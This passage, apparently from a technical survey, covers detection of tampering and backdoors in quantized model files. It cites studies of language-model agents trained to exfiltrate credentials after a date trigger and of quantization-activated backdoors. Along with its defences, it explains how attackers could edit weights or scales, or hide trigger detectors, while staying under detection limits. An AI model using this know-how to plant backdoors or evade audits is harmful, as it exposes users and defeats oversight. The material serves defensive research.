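To avoid flagging any of these builds, the checker has to tolerate a tail share of up to 0.19 per cent. With that limit, the test flagged every model in which at least 0.2 per cent of the weights had been edited. It did not flag the publisher's file, which Liu and Tsai had left out when they set the limit, but one file is weak evidence of how often the test would raise false alarms.

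The wide limit helps an attacker whose own build is close to the reference. That build has a tail share of only 0.018 per cent, and the limit is 0.19 per cent, so the attacker can use the difference for edits. In this model, a check on the tail share would miss up to about two million random one-step edits. If the checker knew the pair of builds, the number would fall to about 200,000. Checking the maximum as well may leave the attacker less room, since randomly placed one-step edits raised it to between 2.4 and 7.1 in another test, presumably because a few of them landed in blocks with an unusually large step.

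Liu and Tsai also tried changing the scales. Multiplying all the superblock scales by 1.02 raised the tail share to 1.3 per cent, which revealed the change, but the model was already producing nonsense. Multiplying them by 1.005 went undetected but raised perplexity by only 0.29 per cent. However, small edits aimed at a particular behaviour changed the model's answers, and none of the statistics detected them.

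A checker should not reuse these limits for other models, but should set new ones from several honest builds of the model in question. Liu and Tsai measured the floors on only one model family and only for GGUF formats. Across versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the share of bytes that differed between two honest builds grew with model size, so a larger model may need a wider limit. A file within the limits may still have been tampered with. If a file exceeds them, the checker should first examine the tensors with the highest figures.

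### Why a threshold of 0.1 is too coarse for int8

An int8 step is much smaller than a 4-bit one. In a .tflite file, the largest weight is usually stored as 127, the top of the range in Google's specification. If that weight is four standard deviations from zero, one step is 4 ÷ 127, or about 0.03 standard deviations.

| Change in the stored integer | Change in the weight, in standard deviations | Counted in the tail share? |
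|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | No |
| 2 | 0.06 | No |
| 3 | 0.09 | No |
| 4 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 116 (from 4 to 120) | 3.65 | Yes |

A dishonest quantizer could round every weight in the tensor the wrong way and the tail share would still be zero, because one step exceeds 0.1 only if the largest weight is more than 12.7 standard deviations from zero. Chen and colleagues planted their backdoors with this kind of rounding. The maximum difference is not much help either, because with the Q4_K limit of 2.36, an integer would have to change by 75 before the test flagged it.

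For many int8 files, the right test is to compare the scales and integers directly and treat any difference as something to explain, because honest copies should be identical. This test detects a single one-step edit and needs no limits set from honest copies. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would also count every one-step edit in this tensor, but a threshold is meant to allow for honest differences, and these files should have none. A converter that divides the largest weight by 127 doesn't search for a scale, so it never has to choose between two that are nearly tied. This kind of quantization is deterministic, meaning that the same weights and settings always give the same integers.

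Liu and Tsai's Q8_0 results support this, since the only differences between processors were in all-zero blocks. Even the k-quants were deterministic on a single machine, with ten repeated runs giving the same file in all 16 combinations of format, machine and build that they tried. For .tflite, a checker can convert the parent in two environments and confirm that the integers agree before relying on an exact comparison. Google's warning that different hardware may not give bit-exact results for the same model applies to running the model and does not affect the integers in the file.

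Two converters may disagree without any tampering when a weight lies exactly halfway between two integers, because one program may round 2.5 to 2 and another to 3. A checker who has the floating-point parent can check each disputed weight by testing whether the error exceeds half a step, as it does when the weight of 0.018 in the first worked example is stored as 3. If it does, either someone altered the integer or the converter deliberately rounds some weights to the farther integer, as EFRAP does.

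### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, changes weights throughout the network. A fine-tuned model therefore never matches its base, and the differences are far larger than those between two builds. A checker can still test whether the differences are larger than honest fine-tuning would cause.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried this on language models that can run commands on a user's computer. They fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to behave normally until the date in the prompt reached 2026. From then on, the models carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's credentials without mentioning it. For comparison, they trained a clean version of each model with the same recipe, leaving out the poisoned half of the data.

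Pallakonda and colleagues compared each tensor with its counterpart in the base model using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. For any value, a certain share of each tensor's weights lies below it, and the KS distance is the largest gap between the two shares. A distance of 0.0067 means the shares never differ by more than 0.67 percentage points. They used the largest distance among the tensors they measured as the model's score.

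| Model | Clean | Poisoned | Ratio | Poisoned, equal training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 0.0058 | 1.95 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 0.0352 | 1.25 |

The poisoned models trained on about twice as much data as the clean ones, for 398 steps rather than 200. The "equal training" columns therefore use the poisoned models after 199 steps. Their weights still changed more than those of the clean models, but for the larger model the ratio was only 1.25, below the cut-off of 1.3 that separated poisoned from clean models after full training.

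A margin this narrow is hard to interpret because there was only one clean model of each size. Nobody knows how much the score would vary if clean training were repeated with a different random seed. The weights of a clean model that learned an additional harmless task might also move as far as those of a poisoned one. The checker also has to know the suspect model's training recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test what happens if the recipe is slightly wrong.

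Pallakonda and colleagues sampled 100,000 weights per tensor. Two independent samples of that size from the same tensor would typically have a KS distance of about 0.004, which is more than the smaller clean model's score. Anyone repeating the measurement can avoid most of this noise by sampling the same positions in both models. The KS distance also ignores position, so it stays the same if two weights swap values, whereas subtracting the files would reveal both changes.

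Pallakonda and colleagues tested the audit only on fine-tuned checkpoints, not quantized ones. Auditing a quantized file would require quantizing the base and the clean model in the same way, because rounding changes the distribution of the weights. With the int8 step of 0.03 standard deviations, about 1.3 per cent of normally distributed weights lie within half a step of zero and round to 0. That alone gives a KS distance of about 0.006 from the unquantized weights, twice the smaller clean model's score.

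Other studies of fine-tuned models have used more clean examples or looked at what the changes do rather than how large they are. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured which words a model's weight changes affect most. When the clean models came from a different training recipe, the method wrongly flagged two of six. Rescaling each model's changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor. The same correction would not suit the SilentCall audit, because that audit measures the size of the changes.

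In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the words that fine-tuning had affected most. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and the large number of clean models makes this a much firmer estimate of the false alarm rate. But the tested models had only 270 million parameters, and fine-tuning had changed all the weights in their main layers. When Bulut instead used LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains small added matrices, the language model found none of 48 backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues also used LoRA, so their audit may depend on how strongly a backdoor shows up in LoRA training.

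Comparison with a clean base model may not be enough to identify a backdoor that quantization activates. *AGENTQ* (2026), which describes such an attack on language models that use tools, reports that the changes were visible only in a layer-by-layer comparison with a trusted clean model, and that even there they looked like harmless LoRA fine-tuning.

Even so, having the base model helps a great deal. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looked for the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights of five backdoored language models, and used them to recognise prompts containing the trigger. The method detected the backdoor perfectly in all five models when the base weights were subtracted, but in only two when they were not. In one of the other three, without the subtraction, it flagged only 6.7 per cent of trigger prompts and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of ordinary ones.

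## Inspecting the stored integers without a reference copy

Someone who downloads a .tflite file from a stranger may have no original to compare it with. But converters use fixed arithmetic to turn weights into integers, which leaves regularities in the file. A later edit can break these regularities, and a short program can check for such breaks without running the model.

### Rules from the LiteRT specification

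Google's 8-bit specification contains several rules that a program can check directly:

| Part of the file | Rule | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every integer lies between −127 and 127 | Flipping the top bit of a stored 0, which gives −128 |
| Zero points of weights | Always 0 | Setting one to 5, which lowers every weight it applies to by five steps |
| Biases | Zero point 0, and scale equal to input scale × weight scale | Doubling a channel's weight scale and nothing else |
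| Pooling, reshaping and padding | Input and output have the same scale and zero point | Changing the scale on one side |
| Softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities | Output scale 1/256 and zero point −128 | Any other pair of values |

If the input scale is 0.01 and the weight scale is 0.005, the bias scale must be their product, 0.00005. Suppose an attacker doubles the weight scale to make one channel respond twice as strongly. The product becomes 0.0001, which no longer matches the bias scale. The attacker can still pass this check just by doubling the bias scale too and halving the stored bias from 2,400 to 1,200, which keeps the real bias at 0.12.

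The program should allow a tiny relative difference in the bias scale, because the converter rounds the product to a 32-bit floating-point number. It also has to group the weights correctly. The output channels are in the first dimension of the weight array for an ordinary convolution, but in the last for a depthwise convolution, which applies a separate small filter to each channel. Some layers use a single scale for all their weights.

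### The largest weight in each channel

Another check is whether each channel contains a 127 or a −127. The scale is usually m ÷ 127, where m is the largest absolute weight in the channel. With this scale, the weight with the largest absolute value becomes exactly 127, or −127 if it is negative, so every channel must contain one of these values unless all its weights are zero.

For example, a 3 × 3 depthwise filter with a scale of 0.005 might contain the integers 127, −62, 4, 0, 31, −88, 15, −7 and 52. The table shows three separate edits to it.

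| Edit | Change in the real weight | Largest absolute integer afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 to 90 | −0.185 | 90 | Breaks the rule |
| 4 to 120 | +0.58 | 127 | Passes |
| 127 to −127 | −1.27 | 127 | Passes |

The last edit is the largest one possible in this channel, and the check misses it.

If only one weight in a channel is at 127 or −127, a random edit has a 1/9 chance of hitting it in this filter. In a channel with 512 × 3 × 3 weights, the chance is 1/4,608. The same check works on GGUF's Q8_0 format, where llama.cpp divides the largest weight in each block of 32 by 127. The next table gives the chance that at least one of several edits spread at random over a layer breaks the rule.

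| Weights sharing a scale | 1 edit | 10 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 3% | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 4,608 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 20% |

Attackers choose which weights to edit and can easily avoid the largest one in each channel. Manipulated rounding of the kind Chen and colleagues used would also pass the check, because a weight that falls exactly on 127 needs no rounding. The check is therefore best at finding accidental corruption and crude edits.

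### Gaps and pile-ups in the histogram

An attacker may find it easier to dequantize a channel, edit the real values and quantize them again. If the edit changes the largest weight, the scale changes too, so the old integers no longer match the new ones.

Suppose the largest weight is 0.635 and the scale is 0.005, as before. Raising that weight to 0.80 raises the scale to 0.0063, so the converter multiplies each old integer by about 0.79 and rounds. If the attacker instead lowers the weight to 0.50, and no other weight is larger, the multiplier is 1.27.

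| Old integer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New integer, largest weight raised to 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| New integer, largest weight lowered to 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

In the middle row, the old 2s and 3s both become 2, and the old 7s and 8s both become 6. Over the whole channel, 255 possible integers map to 203, so about a quarter of the new ones hold roughly twice as many weights as their neighbours. The integers from 102 to 126 are empty, and the edited weight is alone at 127. In the bottom row, 54 of the 255 integers are empty, including 2 and 7.

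These marks are easy to see in a large channel. If 4,608 weights follow a normal distribution and the largest is four standard deviations from zero, each integer near zero holds about 58 weights, give or take 8, while a pile-up holds about 116. A nine-weight filter is too small for a histogram. The checker should look at each channel separately, because channels with different multipliers have gaps in different places, and combining them would fill the gaps in.

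If an edit doesn't change the largest weight, the scale stays the same, so the unedited weights return to their old integers and no gaps appear. Further training can also hide the gaps if it moves most weights by about one quantization step. An honest developer who requantizes an 8-bit file with a new scale also produces gaps, so they are evidence that someone has quantized the weights twice, but not necessarily that someone has tampered with them.

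The checker can also compare the channels within a layer, looking for any with an unusual scale, an unusual share of zeros or many weights at 127. But untampered channels can differ a lot in scale, particularly if the converter has folded a normalization layer into the weights.

### False alarms from honest converters

Some converters choose a scale that is too small for the largest weights to represent the others more precisely. With a scale of 0.004, the weight of 0.635 would need the integer 158.75, so the converter clips it to 127, which dequantizes to 0.508. Every other weight above 0.508 also becomes 127. The channel passes the test for the largest weight, but its histogram has a spike at 127.

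Quantization-aware training can cause the opposite problem. One TensorFlow operation for simulating quantization takes a minimum and maximum for each channel and clips the weights to that range. The scale then depends on the range, not on the largest weight at the end of training. If the range is ±0.635 and the largest weight ends at 0.595, its integer is 119 and the channel contains no 127. Other training tools may not have this effect. Qwix's *ODML Quantization* describes a training mode that quantizes weights "dynamically", which suggests the scale follows their current values.

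Converters also use different integer ranges. An example in the documentation for PyTorch's *quant primitives* has a largest absolute value of 10.2 and 4-bit integers from −8 to 7, so the scale is 20.4 ÷ 15 = 1.36. For 8 bits, the same formula gives a scale of 2m ÷ 255, where m is the largest absolute value. Dividing a weight of m or −m by this scale gives 127.5 or −127.5. After rounding and clipping, 127.5 becomes 127 and −127.5 usually becomes −128, a value that Google's specification forbids.

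Files from the same quantization library can follow different scaling and clipping rules, depending on the library's version and settings. In the code change *Fix scale factor calculation in symmetric quantization*, Jacob explains that one library computed its scale for the range −127 to 127 but clipped to −128 to 127. The change let users choose either range.

A checker can calibrate the tests as follows:

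1. Find out which converter, version and settings produced the file, if possible.
2. Collect clean files made in the same way from similar networks, or make some.
3. Run every test on them and record the results separately for each type of layer.
4. Drop any rule that clean files often break, and set limits for measurements such as the share of weights at 127.
5. Run the remaining tests on the received file.

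A few clean files are not enough to show that false alarms are rare. If 20 clean files raise no alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean files, again with no alarms.

If the limit is set at the most extreme clean value, adding clean examples can also loosen the limit but never tighten it. Khilar met this problem when using weight changes to find backdoors in fine-tuned language models, where one rule set its threshold from the lowest value among the clean models. A limit that, say, 1 per cent of clean channels exceed avoids this.

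If the converter is unknown, an inspector can still compare channels within the file, since a converter normally treats them all alike. One channel without a 127 among 2,000 is more suspicious than 900 such channels, which probably result from the converter's method. However, an attacker could remove the 127s from many channels to make their absence look like a result of conversion. Khilar warns more generally that an attacker can manipulate a rule that depends on the suspect model's own weights.

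No published study appears to have tested these checks on tampered int8 models. The arithmetic shows which edits break a rule, but nobody knows how often real attacks would break one or how many untampered files would fail the checks.

### Backdoors that follow all the rules

A backdoor learned before quantization does not disturb any of these regularities, because the converter applies the same formula to any weights it receives. Suppose training on poisoned data moves a weight from 0.018 to 0.051 and raises the largest weight in its channel from 0.635 to 0.700. The converter computes a new scale of 0.700 ÷ 127 = 0.0055 and stores the largest weight as 127 and the other as 9. The bias scale is still the product of the input and weight scales, and the histogram still has no gaps.

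A backdoor can survive quantization, as it did even with 4-bit weights in the networks that Pandey and Ye tested. A checker who has only the weights must look for traces of the malicious training to find such a backdoor.

### Classifiers trained on weights

The largest set of experiments on this comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several detectors that read only a network's weights. The developers of each detector trained a classifier on a supplied collection of networks labelled clean or backdoored, then tested it on other networks.

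One team summarised each layer with statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, and in some rounds also used eigenvalues of the weight matrix. Another team fed the weights themselves into a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input by a learned coefficient and adds the results. The table gives both teams' results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

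| Task of the networks | Layer statistics | Logistic regression, no reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | not reported |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | not reported |
| Image recognition | not reported | 0.97 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Game playing, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game playing, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.90 |

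Both methods work very well on some tasks and poorly on others. Subtracting a reference model's weights raised the logistic regression's AUC for question answering from 0.90 to 0.97, but did not help with object detection. A third team used eigenvalues along with 100-bin histograms similar to the integer histograms above. The AUC ranged from 0.67 for malware detection to 0.98 for a game-playing task.

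Detection is difficult partly because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the weight in a given position can play a different role in each. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes this problem. For networks trained from scratch to recognise traffic signs, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model already have their neurons in the same order, so sorting their weights discards useful information. In one such group, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

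Reese and colleagues also found that detection became less accurate as networks grew, probably because a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny changes. They consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for the larger models. Weight analysis is much faster once the classifier is trained, so it makes sense as a first screening.

These results do not include quantized networks, and Reese and colleagues warn that quantization can alter weights in ways that imitate or hide a backdoor. For int8, the effect on simple statistics should be small, because rounding with a step of 0.03 standard deviations raises the variance of a layer's weights by less than 0.01 per cent. But a classifier may rely on differences that are just as small, so it would be safer to quantize all its training networks first. This takes little compute, but obtaining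 the networks is harder, since the logistic regression team had between 120 and 288 labelled networks in each TrojAI round.

### Outlier tests on a single model

Another TrojAI method needs no collection of networks and inspects the last layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. If the trigger works on every input, the network has to assign a much wider range of internal features to the attacker's class than to the others. When those features cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, positive weights build up in that class's row and make its sum unusually large.

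In an int8 file, a row's sum is its scale times the sum of its integers. For example, integers that add up to 980 with a scale of 0.005 give 4.9. Suppose the sums for the nine other classes range from −1.1 to 1.3. The method uses Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

Q = (4.9 − 1.3) ÷ (4.9 − (−1.1)) = 3.6 ÷ 6.0 = 0.6

For ten values, the 5 per cent cut-off in standard tables is about 0.47, so this class is suspicious. The cut-off is only a starting point, because the natural variation in these sums depends on the type of network and the data. Reese and colleagues recommend setting it using networks known to be clean and networks known to be backdoored, where those are available.

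The paper reports no test of this method on quantized weights, but ordinary int8 rounding should barely affect it. In a row of 512 weights with a scale of 0.005, the rounding errors mostly cancel and typically change the sum by about 0.03. A source-specific backdoor is a greater problem because the attacker's target class then has to accept only one extra group of inputs.

For language models, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a detector that computes one number from a LoRA adapter, the matrices that LoRA adds to a model. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this takes less than a second on an ordinary processor and requires no guess about the trigger. However, the adapter must be a separate file, because the detector cannot separate the adapter's changes from the original weights after they are merged. It therefore cannot check a GGUF file made from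 a merged model, even without the errors that quantization adds.

Tanveer's scanner combines weight measurements with searches for triggers and inspection of the model's outputs, and it can work with or without a reference. Of five backdoored language models, it labelled four "backdoored" and one "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". The "backdoored" label was therefore informative in this test, but the scanner cleared none of the clean models. Tanveer developed the scanner on these same models, so it may do worse on new ones. The results do not establish how it performs on integer files. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, comes with 4-bit weights, but Tanveer dequantized it to compute gradients for the attack.

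### Weight Surgery and disagreement between layers

Face-recognition networks often turn each photograph into a list of numbers and treat two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are close. Weight Surgery, an attack that Zehavi and Shamir introduced in 2023, edits only the last layer of such a network. It can merge two people, so that the network accepts one as the other, or "shatter" one person, so that the network no longer matches different photographs of that person. The attack needs no trigger and hardly affects how the network recognizes anyone else.

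Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *Identifying Weight Surgery Attacks in Siamese Networks*, detect the attack without a clean copy of the model. Because the earlier layers are untouched, they still distinguish the two merged people. The defence measures the distance between two photographs twice, once at the last non-linear layer and once at the edited final layer. At each layer, it uses normal distributions fitted to 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people to compute a score:

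score = likelihood of "different" ÷ (likelihood of "same" + likelihood of "different")

Suppose that, for a merged pair, the likelihoods of "different" and "same" are 3.0 and 0.1 at the earlier layer, and 0.1 and 1.9 at the final one. The scores are then 0.97 and 0.05. They differ by 0.92, which is a large gap between the two layers, and the defence flags the pair if the difference exceeds a threshold.

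Khan and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 networks that each had one merged pair of people and 1,000 that each had four shattered people. With the threshold set to flag one in 1,000 honest pairs, the defence detected 95.6 per cent of merged pairs and 92.0 per cent of shattered people. At that setting, a border checkpoint making 10,000 honest comparisons a day would have about ten false alarms. With the threshold set to flag one in 10,000 honest pairs, the defence still detected 92.5 per cent of merged pairs.

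The defence is less reliable for people who look alike, because the earlier layer also distinguishes them poorly. An attacker who edits the earlier layers as well may evade detection. The defence needs photographs and internal activations, so it cannot be run on the weights alone. Khan and colleagues used FaceNet, a floating-point network, and did not test a quantized one. For a .tflite file, a checker could obtain the activations by editing a copy of the file to output them. Rounding the activations to int8 would probably change the distances only slightly, but the checker should fit the distributions to the int8 model's outputs.

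### Looking for unexpected operations in the graph

Tampering can also leave every weight unchanged and add new operations to the network. hacnho's *TFLite Trigger Backdoor PoC*, a demonstration on Hugging Face, contains a normal .tflite classifier and a malicious version with a trigger detector in its graph. The two give the same outputs on normal inputs, but given the pair 2337 and −2337, the normal model outputs class 1 and the malicious one outputs class 0.

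The scanner modelscan 0.8.8 reported "No issues found!" for the malicious file, but it had skipped that file. Anyone using a scanner should therefore read its list of skipped files as well as its verdict, and can use hacnho's two files to test whether it handles .tflite at all.

A scanner that reads a model's format may still miss a trigger detector. Promptfoo lists .tflite among the formats its model scanner supports, and describes the scanner's checks for another TensorFlow format as a search for operations that access files or run code. A trigger detector needs no such operations, because it could compare part of an input with a stored value using EQUAL, LESS or GREATER, which are ordinary operations in Google's int8 specification.

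It is more useful to compare the graph with what the network's stated architecture requires:

1. List every type of operation and how often it occurs. An image classifier such as ResNet-18 consists mostly of convolutions, additions and pooling, so a comparison or a conditional branch needs an explanation.
2. Trace every path from the input to the output. A path that bypasses most of the layers and rejoins the network near the end could carry a trigger detector's result.
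3. Look up any custom operation, because its name does not reveal what its code does.
4. Examine constants that feed into comparisons or selections, such as a stored 2337.

Some untampered models will fail the first test. Object detectors, for instance, often use comparisons and selections to discard overlapping boxes. These operations normally act on the main network's results, whereas a trigger detector has to receive the input or something computed from it early on. An attacker can avoid unusual operations by building the trigger detector from convolutions and additions, but the extra path is still visible in the graph. If the attacker hides the trigger detector in spare channels of the existing layers, the graph looks normal and the only evidence is in the weights.

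## Testing behaviour with forward passes alone

Running a model can expose a change that inspecting its weights and graph misses, and it is often the only way to check a sealed device. The checks in this section use only forward passes during testing, although some need preparation with a floating-point copy of the model.

### Stored inputs with recorded outputs

The simplest check compares the suspect model's outputs with those of a trusted copy. The checker runs a set of test inputs through the trusted copy, saves the outputs, and later runs the same inputs through the suspect model. The trusted copy should be the quantized integer file, not the model it was quantized from, because honest quantization also changes some outputs. Both runs should use the same software on the same type of device, since different hardware can give slightly different results for the same file.

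If a change alters a share p of all outputs, the chance that n random inputs reveal it is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a change that alters 0.1 per cent of outputs, p is 0.001:

| Random inputs | Chance of seeing the change |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

If 3,000 inputs show no difference, the checker can be 95 per cent confident that the change affects less than about 0.1 per cent of similar inputs. This limit does not cover inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger. A backdoor that reacts only to its trigger may affect no inputs of the kind tested, in which case testing more of them does not help.

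Many real changes are less precise. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) made 270 altered versions of image classifiers and measured how often ordinary images changed class. The last column applies the formula above to their averages.

| Change to the model | Ordinary images that changed class | Images for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer slightly | 0.24% | about 1,250 |
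| Redirecting one chosen image | 0.86% | about 350 |
| Flipping up to five bits of an int8 model | 2.33% | about 130 |
| Planting a backdoor | 6.44% | about 45 |
| Removing the smallest weights | 11.61% | about 25 |
| Quantizing the weights to between 8 and 4 bits | 21.09% | about 13 |

These numbers are optimistic if the attacker is careful. The backdoored models could lose up to three percentage points of accuracy, and an attacker who accepted a smaller loss would probably change fewer labels. Some models would also need far more images than the average.

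Comparing scores reveals more than comparing classes, because a score can change without changing which class comes first. If someone raises a last-layer weight by one quantization step, from 0.020 to 0.025, and the activation it multiplies is 2, the class score rises by 0.01. With an output scale of 0.1, this rise is a tenth of an output step, so the stored score changes for about one input in ten. Testing about 30 inputs that produce the same activation would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the edit.

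### Inputs chosen to react to weight changes

Sensitive-sample fingerprinting needs fewer inputs because it designs them so that changes in the weights strongly affect the outputs. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) defines an input's sensitivity as the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. In a last layer that returns raw scores, the derivative for each weight is the activation it multiplies, so an activation of 2 adds four times as much sensitivity as an activation of 1. If the activation is 0, the weight can change by any amount without affecting the output.

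The owner prepares the fingerprint as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary image.
2. Adjust its pixels by gradient ascent to increase the sensitivity.
3. Stop after a fixed number of steps, or when the image starts to look too different from the original.
4. Repeat this with other images to build a pool of, say, 100.
5. Pick the image that activates the most neurons, then the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered, and so on.
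6. Run the chosen images through the trusted model and save the outputs.

Step 2 needs gradients, so the owner of an integer model would run it on a floating-point copy and then record the integer model's outputs. Step 5 reduces the number of changes missed because neurons are inactive. In a face-recognition network, ten images activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons that He and colleagues examined, so those images could not reveal changes to the weights that multiply the other 800 neurons' outputs.

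The next table shows how often at least one image changed class, in per cent, for different numbers of images.

| Change to the model | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recognition | 94.1 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.68 | 99.97 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Stop signs misread as one speed limit | 97.90 | 99.97 | 100 | 100 |
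| Weights converted from 32 to 8 bits | 50.29 | 84.68 | 95.23 | 99.14 |

Testing with two ordinary images detected the attack in the second row only 10.6 per cent of the time. The recorded outputs must come from the integer model, because an owner who recorded the floating-point model's outputs would flag an untampered int8 version, as the last row shows. The method also cannot tell tampering from a legitimate update, so the owner has to make a new fingerprint after each update.

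Hoque and colleagues got much weaker results with the same method. Its images changed class in 30.61 per cent of tests on backdoored models. On models with flipped bits, they changed class in only 0.03 per cent of tests, compared with 2.33 per cent for ordinary images. This is probably because the method maximises changes in the scores and does not look for images on which two classes are nearly tied, so a score may change a lot without changing the top class. SDBF, a newer method that searches for images near steep boundaries between classes, reached 48.01 per cent on the models with flipped bits. Boundary images are therefore the better choice when a model returns only a class, while sensitive samples are better suited to models that return scores.

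He and colleagues designed the method for cloud services, where the operator may be dishonest. Hoque and colleagues found that such an operator can often recognise these test images and answer them with the original model. Ordinary images may then be better, even though the checker needs more of them. The problem is smaller for a file on the checker's own device, because a tampered file would have to contain the original network as well.

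### Comparing the integer model with its parent

A checker with no trusted integer file can compare the suspect file with the floating-point model it was quantized from. This can work even if the attacker supplied both, because a quantization-conditioned backdoor is inactive in the floating-point model. The checker runs the same inputs through both models and compares the predicted classes, the scores and, where possible, each layer's activations.

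Rounding an untampered network also causes differences, and the checker has to know how large these normally are. Suppose a neuron adds up 512 products, every activation is 1, and the quantization step is 0.005. Without tampering, rounding typically shifts the sum by about 0.03, as it did for the row sums in the previous section. If an attacker had prepared the parent so that every rounding error was half a step in the same direction, the sum would shift by 512 × 0.0025 = 1.28.

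At 8 bits, a shift of 0.5 would stand out, because the largest shift among 10,000 untampered neurons like this one would be only about 0.13. At 4 bits, a largest weight of 0.635 is stored as 7, so the step is 0.091. The typical shift in an untampered neuron is then about 0.6, so a shift of 0.5 would not stand out.

In *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) looked for such shifts in a ResNet-18 with the kind of backdoor that Ma and colleagues developed. They removed each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in turn and tested the network on images with the trigger to measure how much the backdoor depended on that neuron. They then plotted the activations of the most important neuron and the least important one before and after quantization. The most important neuron's activations shifted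 clearly on clean images and more on images with the trigger, while the least important neuron's activations hardly changed.

The shift on clean images is useful because a checker has clean images but does not know the trigger. Li and colleagues used the trigger to find the neuron, but a checker would have to search all the neurons for unusual shifts. They also used the finding to repair models rather than to detect backdoors. A checker would need to quantize several clean networks in the same way to learn how large a shift is normal.

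A change in accuracy after quantization may be a cruder sign of tampering. Ma and colleagues report accuracy before and after int8 quantization for nine clean networks and nine with quantization-conditioned backdoors. The table gives the change in percentage points for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, in that order.

| Dataset | Clean networks | Backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.01, −0.01, 0 | +0.28, +0.24, +0.18 |
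| CIFAR-10 | +0.06, −0.05, 0 | −0.31, −0.46, −0.43 |
| GTSRB | −0.01, −0.01, −0.02 | +0.20, +0.01, +0.46 |

Accuracy changed between the parent and the quantized model by at least 0.18 points for eight of the nine backdoored networks and never by more than 0.06 for the clean ones, although Ma and colleagues conclude that checking the quantized model's accuracy cannot reveal the attack. A larger change in backdoored networks is plausible because the attacker retrains the parent after fixing the integers, so the two models differ by more than ordinary rounding error. The evidence is thin, as it covers 18 networks and one attack, and an attacker who knew about the test could try to match the two accuracies.

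Counting the images on which the two models disagree should work better than comparing accuracies. If 70 of 10,000 images become wrong and 24 become right, accuracy falls by 0.46 points, but at least 94 predictions have changed. The number of disagreements without tampering depends on the network and the number of bits, as the 21.09 per cent in Hoque and colleagues' table shows, so this test also needs clean networks for comparison.

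With language models, the comparison can be easier. The GGUF attack by Egashira and colleagues needs no trigger, so ordinary requests can expose it if they test the behaviour it changes. A checker could give both models the same 100 programming tasks and count the insecure answers. A gap as large as the widest in that study would be obvious from far fewer tasks. But these tasks would not reveal a model that inserts advertising into travel advice.

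### Token-DiFR and honest 4-bit models

Token-DiFR automates this kind of comparison for language models that the checker can only query. It compares the tokens (words or parts of words) that the served model produces with those expected from a trusted full-precision model. It is meant to allow for the differences that quantization normally causes.

*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether Token-DiFR detects models that turn malicious when quantized. The tests covered three base models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of bad behaviour: refusing harmless requests, inserting chosen content and writing insecure code. Token-DiFR also flagged honest 4-bit models as malicious, so an alarm could not distinguish an attack from ordinary quantization.

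The paper addresses this by calibrating the test with a clean model at the same precision as the served one. In an invented example, 1 per cent of tokens differ between two honest full-precision models, 6 per cent between an honest 4-bit model and a full-precision one, and 12 per cent between a malicious 4-bit model and the same full-precision one. A limit of 2 per cent would flag both 4-bit models, while a limit of 7 per cent, based on the honest 4-bit model, would flag only the malicious one.

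With this change, the test flagged every malicious model and no clean one. However, the checker needs a trusted model to quantize and must know which format the operator uses. The paper used NF4 and FP4, two formats from the bitsandbytes library, so anyone checking a GGUF file would have to recalibrate the test.

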